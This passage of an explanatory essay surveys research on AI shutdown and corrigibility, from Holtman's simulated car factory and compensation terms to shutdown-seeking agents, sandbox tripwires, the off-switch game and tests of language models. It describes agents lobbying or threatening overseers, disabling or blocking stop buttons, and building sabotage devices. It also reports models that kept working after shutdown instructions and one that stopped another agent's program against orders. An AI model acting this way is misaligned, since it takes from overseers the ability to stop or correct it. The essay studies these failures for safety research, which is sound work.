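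### A factory that knows when the button will be pressed

The agent in Holtman's simulated car factory plans by running a copy of the simulator, so it foresees everything. In each of 25 time steps it can build ten petrol cars or ten electric ones. A petrol car earns 2 points until people press a button to stop petrol production, and loses 2 points after that. An electric car always earns 1 point. If the agent leaves people alone, they press the button at the end of step 6. The agent can also build nine petrol cars in a step and use the spare capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press.

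Without compensation, lobbying for delay is a bargain. One more step before the press means ten petrol cars worth 20 points instead of ten electric cars worth 10, and each act of lobbying loses one petrol car worth 2. Holtman varied how many steps a single act of lobbying could move the press:

| Steps of delay per act of lobbying | What the uncorrected agent does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Builds petrol cars for six steps, then electric cars |
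| 0.2 | Lobbies once and gets one more step of petrol cars |
| 0.5 | Lobbies in every step before the press except the last |
| 1 | Holds off the press until the end of the run |
| 5 | Lobbies about one step in five, and nobody ever presses |

At a lobbying power of 5 the agent lobbies less often than at 0.5, yet it leaves people with no working control at all.

Holtman first tried a fixed stopping value. He set the lobbying power at 0.6 and varied what an electric car earned after the press. At 1.5 points the agent lobbied for a later press, at 2.5 it lobbied for an earlier one, and at 2 it didn't lobby. At 2 points, ten electric cars after the press earn as much as ten petrol cars before it, so the agent can earn the same in each step before and after the press. This stays true because nothing in this factory changes the agent's prospects. Designers would have to set the value before starting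 the agent, because if people chose it at the moment of the press, the agent could lobby them about the value instead.

When the agent used a compensation term that it calculated at the button press, it built petrol cars for six steps and then electric cars, at every lobbying power from 0.2 to 5.

Two earlier versions of the term had failed. The 2015 formula averages over the cases in which nobody presses, but the factory agent can be certain that a press is coming, so those cases have probability zero and the average is undefined. Holtman had the simulator fill in a zero, and the agent went back to lobbying. He then dropped the condition about whether anyone presses, but the formula still started counting one step before the press. If the agent had lobbied in that step, its nine petrol cars counted as +2 each under the old goal and −2 each under the new one, which gave it a bonus of 36 points.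 An agent with enough lobbying power brought the press forward to collect the bonus sooner. The final version counts only from the press onward, which removes the bonus.

Holtman also recreated the mechanical arm that presses the button after a lost bet. The agent could bet a step's production, double or nothing. Under the 2015 formula, it took the bet even with a 30% chance of winning. Under the final version, it considered only the odds, refusing at 40% and accepting at 60%. It still got the arm at 60%, because in this simulation the arm came with the bet and used no extra resources. Holtman's remedy is to let the agent place the same bet without an arm and to make building an arm use up resources.

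The remedy depends on the same margin as his test of pressing and disabling the button. In that test, a 1% gain in output was enough for the compensated agent to press the button or disable it. Pressing it at step 3 switched the factory to electric cars early, and disabling it kept the factory on petrol cars to the end.

### What the maintenance penalty protects

The compensated agent knows exactly when people will press the button, but it doesn't use this knowledge in its plans. When it is offered an improved petrol line at step 6, it gives up that step's production to build the line, and people press the button before it ever uses the line.

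For the same reason, the compensated agent neglects equipment that it will need only after the button press. In one run, electric car production will fail at step 10 unless the agent prevents this at step 3 by building one car fewer. The uncorrected agent does so, but the compensated agent doesn't and produces nothing once the equipment fails. With Holtman's maintenance penalty added, the compensated agent gives up the one car to protect the electric line, and it still doesn't lobby.

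The penalty protects the agent's ability to do its job after a press, not the button itself. An agent could keep a perfect electric line and still disable the button for a 1% gain. The penalty also covers only what the after-press goal measures. Because that goal counts only finished cars, the penalty stops the agent from building a second petrol car line that ignores stop signals, but not an engine line that ignores them.

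### The conditions on Holtman's proofs

Holtman proved that before a press the agent acts exactly like one with only the normal goal plus the maintenance penalty, and that after a press it acts exactly like one with only the after-press goal. The proofs need three conditions:

1. The agent can always choose a best action that leaves its scoring rule intact.
2. The score for an outcome doesn't depend on which scoring rule the agent has.
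3. The rest of the world reacts in the same way whichever of the rules is inside the agent.

They do not by themselves rule out interference with the button. To rule it out, Holtman also assumes that pressing or disabling the button takes resources and that the normal goal contains no reward for doing either.

Holtman found that without the third condition, the agent can raise its own compensation. The compensation subtracts what an agent with only the after-press goal would earn, so it rises as that figure falls. The agent can lower the figure by building a device that inspects the agent's computer and sabotages electric car production if it finds only the after-press goal there. The real agent always has the combined rule, so the device goes off only in the calculation, where it raises the compensation. In the simulation, the agent built the device and then lobbied for an earlier press.

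Holtman fixed this by changing the calculation to give the imagined agent the same rule as the real one, so the device has nothing to detect. The improved version needs only a form of the first condition. That condition fails when an outsider offers a large enough bribe for rewriting the rule, as the Bribal Cat did.

### Incentives that come through people

Holtman's *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a design that is easier to inspect. The agent plans in a model of the world where pressing the stop button has no effect on the agent, then carries out the chosen action in the real world, where the button works. It therefore has no direct incentive to protect itself from the button.

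An indirect incentive remains because the model also contains people. Holtman imagines an agent that makes paperclips and considers threatening to kill everyone unless they help. If the model predicts human behaviour well, it will predict that threats work better once people can't reach the button, presumably because people who believe they can stop the agent will try that before they give in. The agent then has a reason to block access to the button, even though the button does nothing in its own plans.

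Whether the agent tries coercion depends on who would win a race to the button. If its overseers win every race in the model, coercion fails there and the agent has no reason to try it. If the agent has a good chance of winning, coercion may be its best plan. Holtman adds an automatic stop for any agent that expects to score above a set limit. A coercion plan might raise the expected score enough to trigger this stop before the agent's first move, which he calls the lucky case.

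People in the model can also behave in ways that real people would not. In one of Holtman's earlier simulations, the simulated people physically attacked the agent because the terminal for correcting it didn't work. An agent that plans for such an attack may prepare for a conflict that its real users have no reason to start. The compensation term has a similar gap, as Holtman reports a case in which an agent that provably met all six of his conditions could still do some "lobbying for other reasons".

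### Constructions from 2025 and 2026

*Corrigibility Transformation* removes the direct incentive by letting the agent refuse any stop request without penalty, rewarding each action as if the agent had refused, and adding a small bonus for accepting. For the report writer, working is then worth 10 and sending the reassuring note 9.5, so it has no reason to send the note. With a bonus of 0.1, working while accepting stop requests earns 10.1, the highest score available.

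The agent receives this reward when it chooses an action, before anything has happened, and it gives no weight to later rewards, so a later stop can't change what it receives. Under the central theorem's definition, a goal is corrigible if the best actions stay the same when somebody guarantees that the goal will survive every authorized change. The theorem proves that the transformation makes any goal corrigible, provided the original goal places no value on which goal the agent has.

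A second part of the theorem is that the agent performs as well as the original until the first request. It assumes that an action has the same results whichever goal the agent has, except that a change of goal may fail. This assumption resembles Holtman's third condition. Rubi Hudson, the paper's author, expects violations in practice to favour the transformed agent, since people are more likely to cooperate with a system they can correct.

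In the grid where agents had mostly refused to shut down even for 128 points, transformed agents accepted shutdown in 89% of test runs, and in 92% when only the authorized shutdown tile was active. The tile sent a request only 90% of the time, so they accepted about as often as they could. Hudson also trained agents that couldn't refuse. In 63% and 80% of runs, these agents pressed a button that disabled the requests. Free refusal is meant to remove the incentive to do this.

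But the theorem allows some of the earlier failures. Suppose the report writer can again delete its stop channel to free memory, raising the value of the report to 10.01. Deleting it is the best action whether or not the goal is sure to survive, so the definition still counts the goal as corrigible. A company that offers useful figures in exchange for a reassuring note can get one from this agent too. The paper concedes that an agent may prevent shutdown as a side effect, and states in a footnote that blocking requests must leave the agent at least slightly worse off. Holtman made the same assumption about disabling the button, and Carey's game violates it by giving the agent a trivial gain for doing so.

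An extension penalizes any action that creates a new agent that doesn't accept changes. It assumes that designers already have a list of these actions. On the construction site, somebody would have to recognize that writing control software for a crane belongs on the list.

Other recent results cover narrower situations. Benavoli and colleagues give their agent a BLOCK action, which prevents its shutdown, and a CAUSE action, which brings it about. They require BLOCK to be the worse choice whenever the person has told the agent to stop. This doesn't cover a note the agent sends to keep the person from giving that instruction. *The Law of Stop* (2026) notes that, in practice, the surrounding infrastructure must be able to cope when the system moves to a safe state. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* begins with a one-round game in which an assistant can disable its off switch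 and act, wait for a person's decision, or turn itself off. New agents can't arise in a single round, so the paper considers them only in its later settings.

In two papers, an agent keeps its button working because this serves a broader goal. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), a robot tries to increase people's power to achieve a wide range of goals. Being able to pause the robot is part of that power, so the robot usually enables its pause button. It usually leaves disabled a second button that would destroy it, because people would then lose its help permanently.

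Whether this robot enables its destroy button depends on how likely people are to press it. Suppose people's power is 100 with the robot's help. If each button has a 1% chance of being pressed, the robot enables the destroy button only if people would have more power without the robot. If the chance for the destroy button falls to 0.1%, the robot enables both buttons if people could keep at least about 92 of the 100 on their own. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) reports a similar result for people who would keep 90: the robot enables only the pause button when the chance of a pause is below about 1 in 11 and the chance of destruction isn't negligible. In both models, the robot enables the destroy button only when people are very unlikely to press it.

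## Designs that do not value the two equally

Soares and colleagues warned that an agent that places a high value on stopping might do harm to get people to press its button. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) nevertheless propose building agents that value only being shut down. They think such an agent would be safer than one that resists shutdown, and that designers can deal with the risk of it provoking people into pressing the button.

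### An agent that works to be switched off

If this agent had free access to its own off button, it would press it without doing any useful work. So the designers put a barrier in front of the button and offer to remove it in exchange for work. For example, they might lock the button in a safe that only a skilled hacker could open. An agent that can't hack does its tasks so that people will open the safe. If it learns to hack, it opens the safe and shuts down instead of using that skill against people.

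Designers can therefore also use the barrier as a tripwire for whichever ability worries them. For example, they can put the shutdown instructions on a website if they don't want the agent to reach the internet, or put the button just outside the door if they want to keep a robot in a locked room.

Goldstein and Robinson see another advantage in training, where designers can reward shutdown more easily than they can give an agent the exact weights that indifference requires. Designers could define shutdown as computer use below some threshold, and reward the agent whenever its use falls that low.

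The other advantage of giving an agent the goal of shutting down is that it stops acting once it succeeds. An agent whose goal is to make at least a thousand paperclips can never be quite sure that it has made them. Even at 99.999% confidence, it has a reason to count again or make more, and it could keep using resources indefinitely. A shutdown goal avoids this problem because the agent can't keep checking after it shuts down, and while it is still running it has little reason to think it has already shut down.

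This argument depends on what the agent counts as shutdown. An agent that wanted only a temporary shutdown might first set up defences so that nobody could disable it permanently while it was off. An agent that regarded every copy of itself as part of itself might try to destroy all the copies, and destroy much else in the process.

### The reply to the manipulation worry

Suppose the report-writing agent values being shut down at 1 and everything else at 0, so its expected value is the probability that it gets shut down. The user has promised to shut it down in return for a good report, and the agent puts the probability that it finishes the report and the user keeps the promise at 0.9. If it ruins the report in an alarming way, the user will shut it down with probability 0.95, so the agent ruins the report.

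Goldstein and Robinson treat this as a fault in the environment that designers can correct. If an agent meant to draw cute animals produces disturbing pictures to get itself switched off, people switch it off and change the setup for the next version. They suggest answering misconduct with a slow shutdown, which leaves the agent running but cuts its computing power until it can no longer manipulate anyone. If the report writer values that state at 0.5, ruining the report is worth 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475, much less than the 0.9 for honest work.

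The slow shutdown is effective against an agent that has to keep misbehaving to get what it wants. It is less effective if the agent has already started a program that will delete the user's files unless the user grants a full shutdown, because the user must then reward the threat or lose the files. Learning from failure is also a good policy only while the failures are about as minor as a disturbing picture.

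Goldstein and Robinson argue that the worry would be decisive only if somebody showed that no environment can work. That requires too much of critics, since designers who are about to release an agent need grounds for thinking that their particular environment works. Goldstein and Robinson also suggest avoiding the problem by using shutdown-seeking agents only to test a development process, and giving the released agents some other goal. They acknowledge that the released agents would then have no tripwire.

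They also expect a shutdown-seeking agent to build safe helpers, because a helper with the wrong goal could cause trouble for its maker as well. This gives the construction agent some reason to be careful while it is running. But its goal is fully met once it shuts down, so that goal gives it no reason to care whether the cranes stop too.

Finally, the agent may resist if people try to remove its shutdown goal, since without that goal it would be less likely to shut down. Goldstein and Robinson accept this, and claim only that people can stop the agent, not that they can correct it.

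### Shutdown as a failsafe

In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, the computer scientist Conitzer (2026) describes an agent whose primary goal is to shut itself down and whose secondary goal, if it can't, is to be helpful. Designers can apply any other safety method to the secondary goal, and the shutdown goal matters only if the agent turns out to be more capable than they expected.

Conitzer imagines two sandboxes, one inside the other. A sandbox is a closed computing environment that limits what a program can reach. The agent works in the inner one and communicates with people through a narrow channel such as text messages. The designers make the outer sandbox as strong as they can and the inner one deliberately weak, and they place a simple, fast shutdown button just outside the inner one.

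Every dangerous ability should give the agent a quick way out of the inner sandbox. For instance, a single visit to a certain public website could open the sandbox, so an agent that gained free access to the web would use that access to shut down. To catch an agent that understands people well enough to manipulate them, designers could add puzzles about what people believe and want. These puzzles must be easier than manipulating the people who run the system.

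If they are harder, the agent can influence people through its text channel but can't reach the button. This is the provoking agent described in the opening section. Conitzer recognises this danger and says designers may not get every such judgment right.

The agent may also waste time looking for a way to get itself shut down. Suppose it values shutdown 100 points more than finishing the report, and an hour of searching lowers the report's value by 0.1 points. Searching is the better choice if the hour has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. If shutdown takes absolute priority over the secondary goal, any chance above zero is enough. Conitzer thinks designers can set things up so that the agent soon does better by giving up the search and working. That seems to require that the priority be finite and that the agent find a way to get shut down either quickly or never.

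An exit that takes years to find would create a different problem, because people might come to depend on the agent, perhaps for their survival, before it works out how to shut itself down.

The choice of goal also creates difficulties. An agent whose only goal is to press the button might find a way to press it without shutting down, while one whose only goal is to be off might choose a destructive way to shut down. Conitzer suggests giving the agent the goal of shutting down by pressing the button. Even then, an agent previously trained to complete every objective it receives might delay shutdown until it had achieved its secondary objective, and change the world a good deal in the meantime.

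To show how much the design takes for granted, he sketches a proof that people using it would never build a dangerous AI. It assumes that for every dangerous level of ability there is a lower level at which four things hold:

- That lower level is enough to get out of the inner sandbox.
- People test an AI at or slightly above it before they build anything dangerous.
- The AI they test gets out and presses the button immediately.
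- People then stop building stronger AIs.

The conclusion follows easily from the assumptions, which Conitzer calls rather strong. The last assumption is about people rather than the agent. After a shutdown, a company might strengthen the inner sandbox and try again until it had an agent that was dangerous but still couldn't reach its button.

### A press that tells the robot something

The agents discussed so far have a stake in whether people press the button but learn nothing from the press about whether their plan was good. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) studied a robot that tries to do what is best for a particular human, but isn't sure what that is and treats the press as evidence of it.

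The robot can carry out its plan without allowing the human to intervene, switch itself off, or defer, which means proposing the plan and letting the human decide. Carrying out the plan is worth whatever the plan is worth to the human, and switching off is worth 0.

Suppose the plan is worth +10 or −10 with equal probability, and the human knows which. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−10) = 0, and switching off is also worth 0. Deferring is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, because the human approves the plan when it is good and presses the off switch when it is bad, so the robot defers.

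In this game, an approved plan is worth 10 and a press is worth 0, yet the robot loses by preventing a press. The press would have stopped a bad plan, so preventing it replaces 0 with −10. The formula d(S − F) from the opening section would give the robot an incentive to prevent presses, but it applies only when the robot can move probability from one case to the other without changing what either case is worth.

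The value of deferring would fall from 5 to 2.5 if a reassuring note led the human to approve half of all bad plans, or if an alarming note led the human to reject half of all good ones. The robot therefore has a reason not to send either note, even if writing them takes no effort.

It also has a reason to keep the switch working. Without a working switch it can score at most 0, so it would give up as much as 5 points to repair a broken one, while the indifferent agent on the building site wouldn't give up even 0.01 points.

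All of this depends on the button press being connected to the plan's real value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast the human with a bolt of lightning that might switch the robot off at random. Lightning gives the robot no information about the plan, so the robot never gains by leaving itself exposed to it, and usually loses.

### Human error and robot confidence

Now let the human make the wrong decision with probability e, and let q be the robot's probability that the plan is good. Acting at once is worth 20q − 10. Deferring is worth

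10q(1 − e) − 10(1 − q)e = 10(q − e).

| Robot's probability that the plan is good | Act at once | Defer, human never errs | Defer, human errs 5% of the time | Defer, human errs 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | **5** | **4.5** | **3** |
| 0.9 | 8 | **9** | **8.5** | 7 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | **9.9** | 9.4 | 7.9 |

The figures in bold are higher than the value of acting at once. If the robot thinks the plan is more likely to be good than bad, deferring has a higher value than acting when e is less than 1 − q. The robot therefore lets the human decide only if it thinks the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot is.

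Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot never does worse by deferring to a human who makes no mistakes, and does strictly better if it thinks its plan could be either good or bad. They also considered a human who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. They showed that if the robot's uncertainty follows a bell curve, its incentive to defer to this human grows as the curve widens and shrinks as the human becomes less reliable.

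A robot with no uncertainty has nothing to learn, so it defers only to a human who never errs. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also shows, in a related model, that deferring is never optimal for such a robot when the human is prone to error. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out the robot's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, so the result isn't limited to bell curves or to one pattern of mistakes.

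Sometimes the robot is right not to defer to a human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. But the robot decides whether to defer using its own estimate of how often the human errs, so if it underestimates a competent adult, it may wrongly refuse to defer to that adult too.

Designers might try to keep the robot permanently unsure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that exaggerating its uncertainty strengthens the incentive to defer but makes the robot less useful, especially when it has many plans to choose from. They also note that the switch is the robot's only source of information in their game. If it had another source, it might disable the switch, learn from that source, and then decide for itself.

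### When each side knows something different

The game also assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) dropped this assumption and found that a robot may bypass even a human who always makes the best decision possible with the information available.

In their example, a human wants an assistant to delete some files. The computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only the human knows which. The assistant has a piece of code written for one of the two versions, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code gives these results:

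| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| **Computer runs 1.0** | +3 | −5 |
| **Computer runs 2.0** | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human has to decide without knowing which code the assistant has. The average result is −1 on version 1.0, so the human refuses, and +2 on version 2.0, so the human agrees. Always asking is therefore worth (−1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1 overall.

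The human and the assistant do better if the assistant runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code. This policy is worth (3 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.75. The assistant therefore bypasses the off switch half the time, even though it has exactly the same goal as the human.

The assistant could solve the problem here by telling the human which code it has. The human could then approve only the matching combinations, for an average of (3 + 5) ÷ 4 = 2. Garber and colleagues proved that an assistant able to pass on everything it observes can always leave the decision to the human. But they also found cases where giving the human more information, or allowing limited communication, leads the assistant to defer less. These are the cases to worry about, because a capable agent may know far more than it can explain to its user.

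### What a request adds to the shutdown theorems

Drawing on the off-switch game, Thorstad replies that Thornley's theorems leave out the information a request to stop gives the agent. He adds a step to Thornley's model in which a person may ask the agent to shut down before it decides whether to interfere with its stop button. In a richer version, the person could also say how bad they expect the outcome to be.

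Once the person has asked, an agent that respects their wishes may object to interference itself, which Thornley's First Theorem rules out by assumption.

A request to stop can be strong evidence against carrying on. Suppose a plan has a 99.5% chance of being worth 10 and a 0.5% chance of being worth −1,000, so its expected value is 4.95. A person who judges plans correctly 95% of the time then asks the agent to stop. The chance of disaster rises to about 8.7%, and the expected value of carrying on falls to about −78, so the agent should stop even though the plan is still probably fine.

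The same figures help answer the objection that an agent might prevent the request from ever coming. Before anyone has spoken, letting this person decide is worth about 9.20, compared with 4.95 for acting alone, so the agent would rather keep the channel open. It would still defer if the person were wrong almost a third of the time.

The calculation assumes that the agent's score measures what is good for people. If the report writer's only goal is a long report, a request to stop is no evidence that the report will be short. Thorstad holds that anyone who expects agents to resist in a catastrophe must assume that the agents would badly misunderstand human preferences or largely not care about them, and must defend that assumption. He is right that the theorems don't justify it, since they start from whatever preferences the agent has.

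### A robot with the wrong model

Carey describes how the assumption could come true by accident. In his game, introduced earlier, a sign error in a tenth of cases makes the system count a loss of 50 as a gain of 54. In one version of the game, the system has no built-in obedience, so it treats a shutdown order as evidence about what people want and then decides for itself whether to obey.

The faulty system values the risky action at either 2 or 54. Both are more than the 1 it expects from the safe action, so nothing a person says can make it prefer stopping, and it ignores the order to stop. The sign error and the bad outcome coincide in 5% of cases, which lowers the average result by 2.5 points, more than the 2 points people can gain at most.

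Building obedience into the system helps as long as it can't avoid the place where it receives orders. People can then ask for the safe action and order a shutdown if the system heads for the risky action, which is worth 0.9 on average. The fixed rule is what protects them, because the faulty system still learns nothing useful from the order.

Soares and colleagues had made a similar point with a cruder example. Suppose programmers build an agent to maximize people's inner satisfaction, leave it uncertain about what produces satisfaction, and expect to correct it by telling it when they are unhappy. Soares and colleagues expect that the agent would investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, and would resist being turned off while it was drugging people. The agent is uncertain about how to satisfy people, but not about whether satisfaction is the right thing to maximize.

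Testing the model first may not reveal the error. Under one proposal, a system follows a person's instructions for a trial period and checks whether its model predicts them. If it predicts them poorly, it defers to the person permanently. Carey imagines a system that can't tell a good action from a bad one and records both under the same name. During the trial, the person keeps choosing the good action, and the system predicts this perfectly. After the trial, it performs the bad one every time. If the good action was shutting down, the system could ignore shutdown instructions for ever.

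The 10% error rate is an assumption, not an estimate of how often real designers would make such a mistake. But a stop button is for cases where something else has gone wrong, while the proof that the robot defers assumes that the relevant parts are right. Carey would prefer a small, separately checked module that can override the rest of the system when people order a shutdown. The original problem then returns, because the system must have no incentive to remove the module.

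### A robot that mishears, or would rather not know

Neth (2025) argues in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that a robot may fail to defer even if its designers have not made the kind of error Carey describes. In his example, an assistant called Rob considers booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the hotel's value to her could be anything from −10 to 90, with every value equally likely, so booking it outright is worth 40 on average. If Rob asks first, Alice agrees in 90% of cases, and in those the hotel is worth 45 on average, so asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5.

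Asking is better by only half a point, and the calculation assumes that Rob always understands the answer. If Rob mistakes yes for no, or no for yes, with probability e, asking is worth 40.5 − 41e, so Rob books without asking when e is above about 1.2%.

If Rob is less confident, asking remains better than booking even when he mishears more often. With values from −40 to 60, booking is worth 10 and asking is worth 18, and asking remains better until Rob mishears about 31% of the time. Mishearing therefore matters most when Rob is already nearly sure. If his confidence is justified, Alice loses little, since skipping the question lowers her average result by at most half a point in the first example. A robot that is nearly sure and wrong could do much more damage.

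Neth also argues that an agent may not want the information. The case for deferring resembles the statistician I. J. Good's theorem that free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent's decision. The theorem assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility and is certain that it will revise its beliefs as probability theory requires.

Designers may have reasons to build agents that don't fit this description. Many people give extra weight to the worst possible outcome and might want their agents to do the same. Such an agent can prefer not to look at evidence because the evidence might mislead it. Revising beliefs exactly also takes too much computation in realistic problems, so agents will have to approximate. Neth points out that an agent that gives any probability to revising its beliefs wrongly will, in some situations, do best by refusing free information.

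This shows that deferring isn't guaranteed, but it doesn't show that refusals would be common. For the plan with a small chance of disaster, deferring beat acting by more than 4 points, and a slight fault in the agent's reasoning probably wouldn't reverse that. The argument is more troubling for ordinary decisions, where the advantage of asking may be as small as Rob's half point.

### An aversion to touching the button

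The remaining design keeps the agent's other goals and adds a dislike of interfering with the button. Programmers could write this into the goal as penalties for deceiving people, blocking the button and building agents without one. Or they could train the agent until it avoids such behaviour.

Soares and his co-authors objected that penalties lead an agent to look for loopholes. If an agent's programmers would change its goal on realising it was wrong, the agent still has a reason to make them believe the goal is right, even if it loses points for deceiving them. They compare the design to a toaster that burns the bread, which they say should not be fixed by adding a refrigerating element that competes with the heating coil.

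Thornley considers training instead of written penalties. Suppose designers train an agent by lowering its reward whenever it blocks a person's way to the button. After enough training, the agent lets the person through every time. It may have learned to leave the button alone in general, or only not to stand in the way.

A capable agent has many other ways to keep people from pressing the button. It could hide the behaviour that would make them want to stop it, argue them out of pressing, make promises or threats, get another agent to block the button, or set up a decoy. Designers can train against each method they think of, but the agent might learn a separate aversion to each of those and none to the methods they missed. Thornley thinks this is a real possibility because no simple formula defines manipulating a button, and because nobody understood AI systems well enough to tell whether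 an agent had learned a general aversion or only separate ones.

The aversion might also be too weak. Suppose the report writer has a stopping value of 4, and its aversion to sending a reassuring note outweighs any gain of less than 2 points. When the report is worth 10, the note would gain it only 0.75, so it doesn't send one. Once the report is worth more than 16.25, the gain exceeds 2 and the agent sends the note. If it finds a way to make the report worth 100, the note gains it 18.75. An aversion that held throughout training can therefore fail the first time the agent could produce something unusually valuable.

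A very strong aversion creates the difficulties that Holtman found with large penalties, and it still doesn't deter the agent from using methods it doesn't cover. Thornley concludes that such training can be at most part of a solution. He favors agents that have no preference between runs of different lengths, but Thorstad objects that these agents pass up the better results that a longer run can bring.

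Thorstad answers that designers would have to train the aversion separately only if their agents were otherwise disposed to cause catastrophes and resist requests to stop. An agent with a general respect for what people want would already have a reason to leave the button alone. Thornley argues that it is hard to build agents that always do what people want, but Thorstad thinks an agent could fall short of that and still be far from causing a catastrophe after an emphatic warning.

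Thorstad makes a related point about narrow training in discussing a different theorem by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár. The theorem assumes that training determines nothing about how an agent behaves in situations it hasn't met. Thorstad replies that current systems learn general features of situations. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino one, although it has never encountered one.

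That is a good reason to expect an aversion to sabotage to extend beyond the exact methods in training, at least to plainly similar ones. For example, cutting the wire to the button resembles blocking the way to it. But the aversion may not extend to writing a cheerful progress note, which resembles good service, because an agent could learn a sound concept of sabotage that doesn't include it.

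## Language models told to finish a task and to allow shutdown

In the cases so far, designers could set S to 10, but a user who tells a language model to "write the report, but stop if asked" sets no number for either stopping or finishing. The model has to work out from the words which instruction takes priority. Tests on language models mostly show whether models stop or keep working when they can't do both. Few tests examine the separate question of whether a model would prefer to be asked to stop or not to be asked.

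### Unfinished maths problems

Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risk, ran the best-known of these tests. According to Thorstad, they had thirteen models work through a list of maths problems, using a command to fetch each one. Partway through, the models were told that using the command again would trigger a shutdown. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later questions.

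When the instructions didn't tell the models to allow shutdown, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted it in 88% to 95% of runs. Thorstad doesn't find this surprising, because the researchers had told the models to finish the problems and had given them no reason to think that a shutdown would do anything except interrupt the work.

The researchers then told the models to comply with a shutdown. Resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when told explicitly to allow the shutdown even if it interfered with the current task, but in only 2% when told that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

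A plain instruction to allow shutdown was enough for GPT-5, but Grok 4 hardly responded until the prompt explicitly put that instruction above everything else. A user who writes "stop if asked" can't tell from the wording whether it will be enough for a given model.

Thorstad cautions that the experiment used a single task in which nobody could come to harm, and that one model out of thirteen accounted for most of the resistance to explicit instructions. These are good reasons not to draw the inference he is examining, that future systems would resist shutdown in a catastrophe. The lack of harm matters less to the narrower question of which instruction a model follows when the two conflict. Whatever the stakes, a model that keeps solving easy maths problems after its user has told it to allow a shutdown has misjudged which instruction takes priority.

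### Whether the instructions were ambiguous

Thorstad also cites a follow-up by Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies how models arrive at their outputs. They attributed the models' behavior to the instructions, because the user had asked for two things that turned out to conflict and hadn't said which mattered more.

They built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and applied a stricter standard, under which a model passed only if its very next step was to run the command that led to the shutdown. A model that looked around first and then let the shutdown happen still failed. They ran each version 1,000 times:

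| What the model was told, or when the shutdown came | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| No stop clause | 7% |
| Comply if a shutdown message appears | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown comes before all other instructions, and the way to allow it is to keep running the command | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the model has handed in its answers | 100% |

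With the two clearest sets of instructions, o3 and o4-mini also made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 runs each.

The third version added a ranking of the instructions and an explanation of how to comply. The team added the explanation because Gemini sometimes did nothing, apparently treating inaction as the way to accept a shutdown. So the rise from 84% to 100% isn't all due to the ranking.

Gemini's written reasoning partly supports the team's account. When Gemini failed to comply, its reasoning said that it had to finish its task or at least save its progress. In a third of the failures without a stop clause, the reasoning also raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge. That share rose to 89% with the basic clause, though there were far fewer failures. Failures that involve this suspicion may be attempts to do what the user seems to want.

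Palisade's staff agreed that the models were trying to finish a task, not to survive, and said they had never claimed otherwise. But they didn't accept that ambiguity explained all the resistance, because some models still resisted after being told explicitly which instruction took priority. Resistance also increased when Palisade moved the stop clause from the user's message to the developer's instructions, which are meant to carry more weight. Harder maths problems made almost no difference, which is evidence against the idea that the models treated the test as a puzzle because the problems were suspiciously easy. The DeepMind team tried Palisade's clarified wording in its own version of the test and confirmed that it worked less well than DeepMind's wording.

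The two accounts are closer than they seem. An agent can resist being stopped without having a wish to survive. The report writer with a stopping value of 4 has only the goal of finishing its report, and Gemini behaved similarly because it accepted shutdown every time once it had submitted its answers and had nothing to lose by stopping. The DeepMind results show that a sentence can make stopping rank above finishing. Palisade's results show that the sentence's effect varies with the model and with where it appears, so a sentence that works in one product may need testing again in the next.

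### Newer models and the same clause

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a model from October 2026, also disabled shutdown software less often when explicitly told to allow shutdown than when only warned about it. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that the Beijing safety group Fangcun AI found the model did so in 39% of tests after a warning that shutdown was imminent, and in 2% after an explicit instruction to allow it. Fangcun's researchers attributed the remaining problem to the model's "drive to finish the job".

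In another of Fangcun's tests, the model stopped another AI agent's program during a long task to free memory, although its instructions explicitly said not to interfere with that program.

Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) reports that a larger model from the same company interfered with its shutdown in 40% of relevant cases without additional guardrails, and in 12% with them. Guardrails are protections that a company puts around a model when offering it to the public, so this comparison doesn't show what a stop clause would do. DeepSeek commissioned the assessment but had no say in the tests or the findings.

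Both groups warn that the models often seemed to recognise the tests. This could bias the results in either direction. A model may behave better than it otherwise would if it detects that it is being observed, but worse if it interprets the shutdown as a puzzle, as Gemini sometimes did.

### Stop requests in the middle of ordinary work

A shutdown in the middle of a maths quiz is odd. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) instead inserted stop requests into recordings of programming work. Elliott Thornley, whose theorems appeared in earlier sections, is a co-author.

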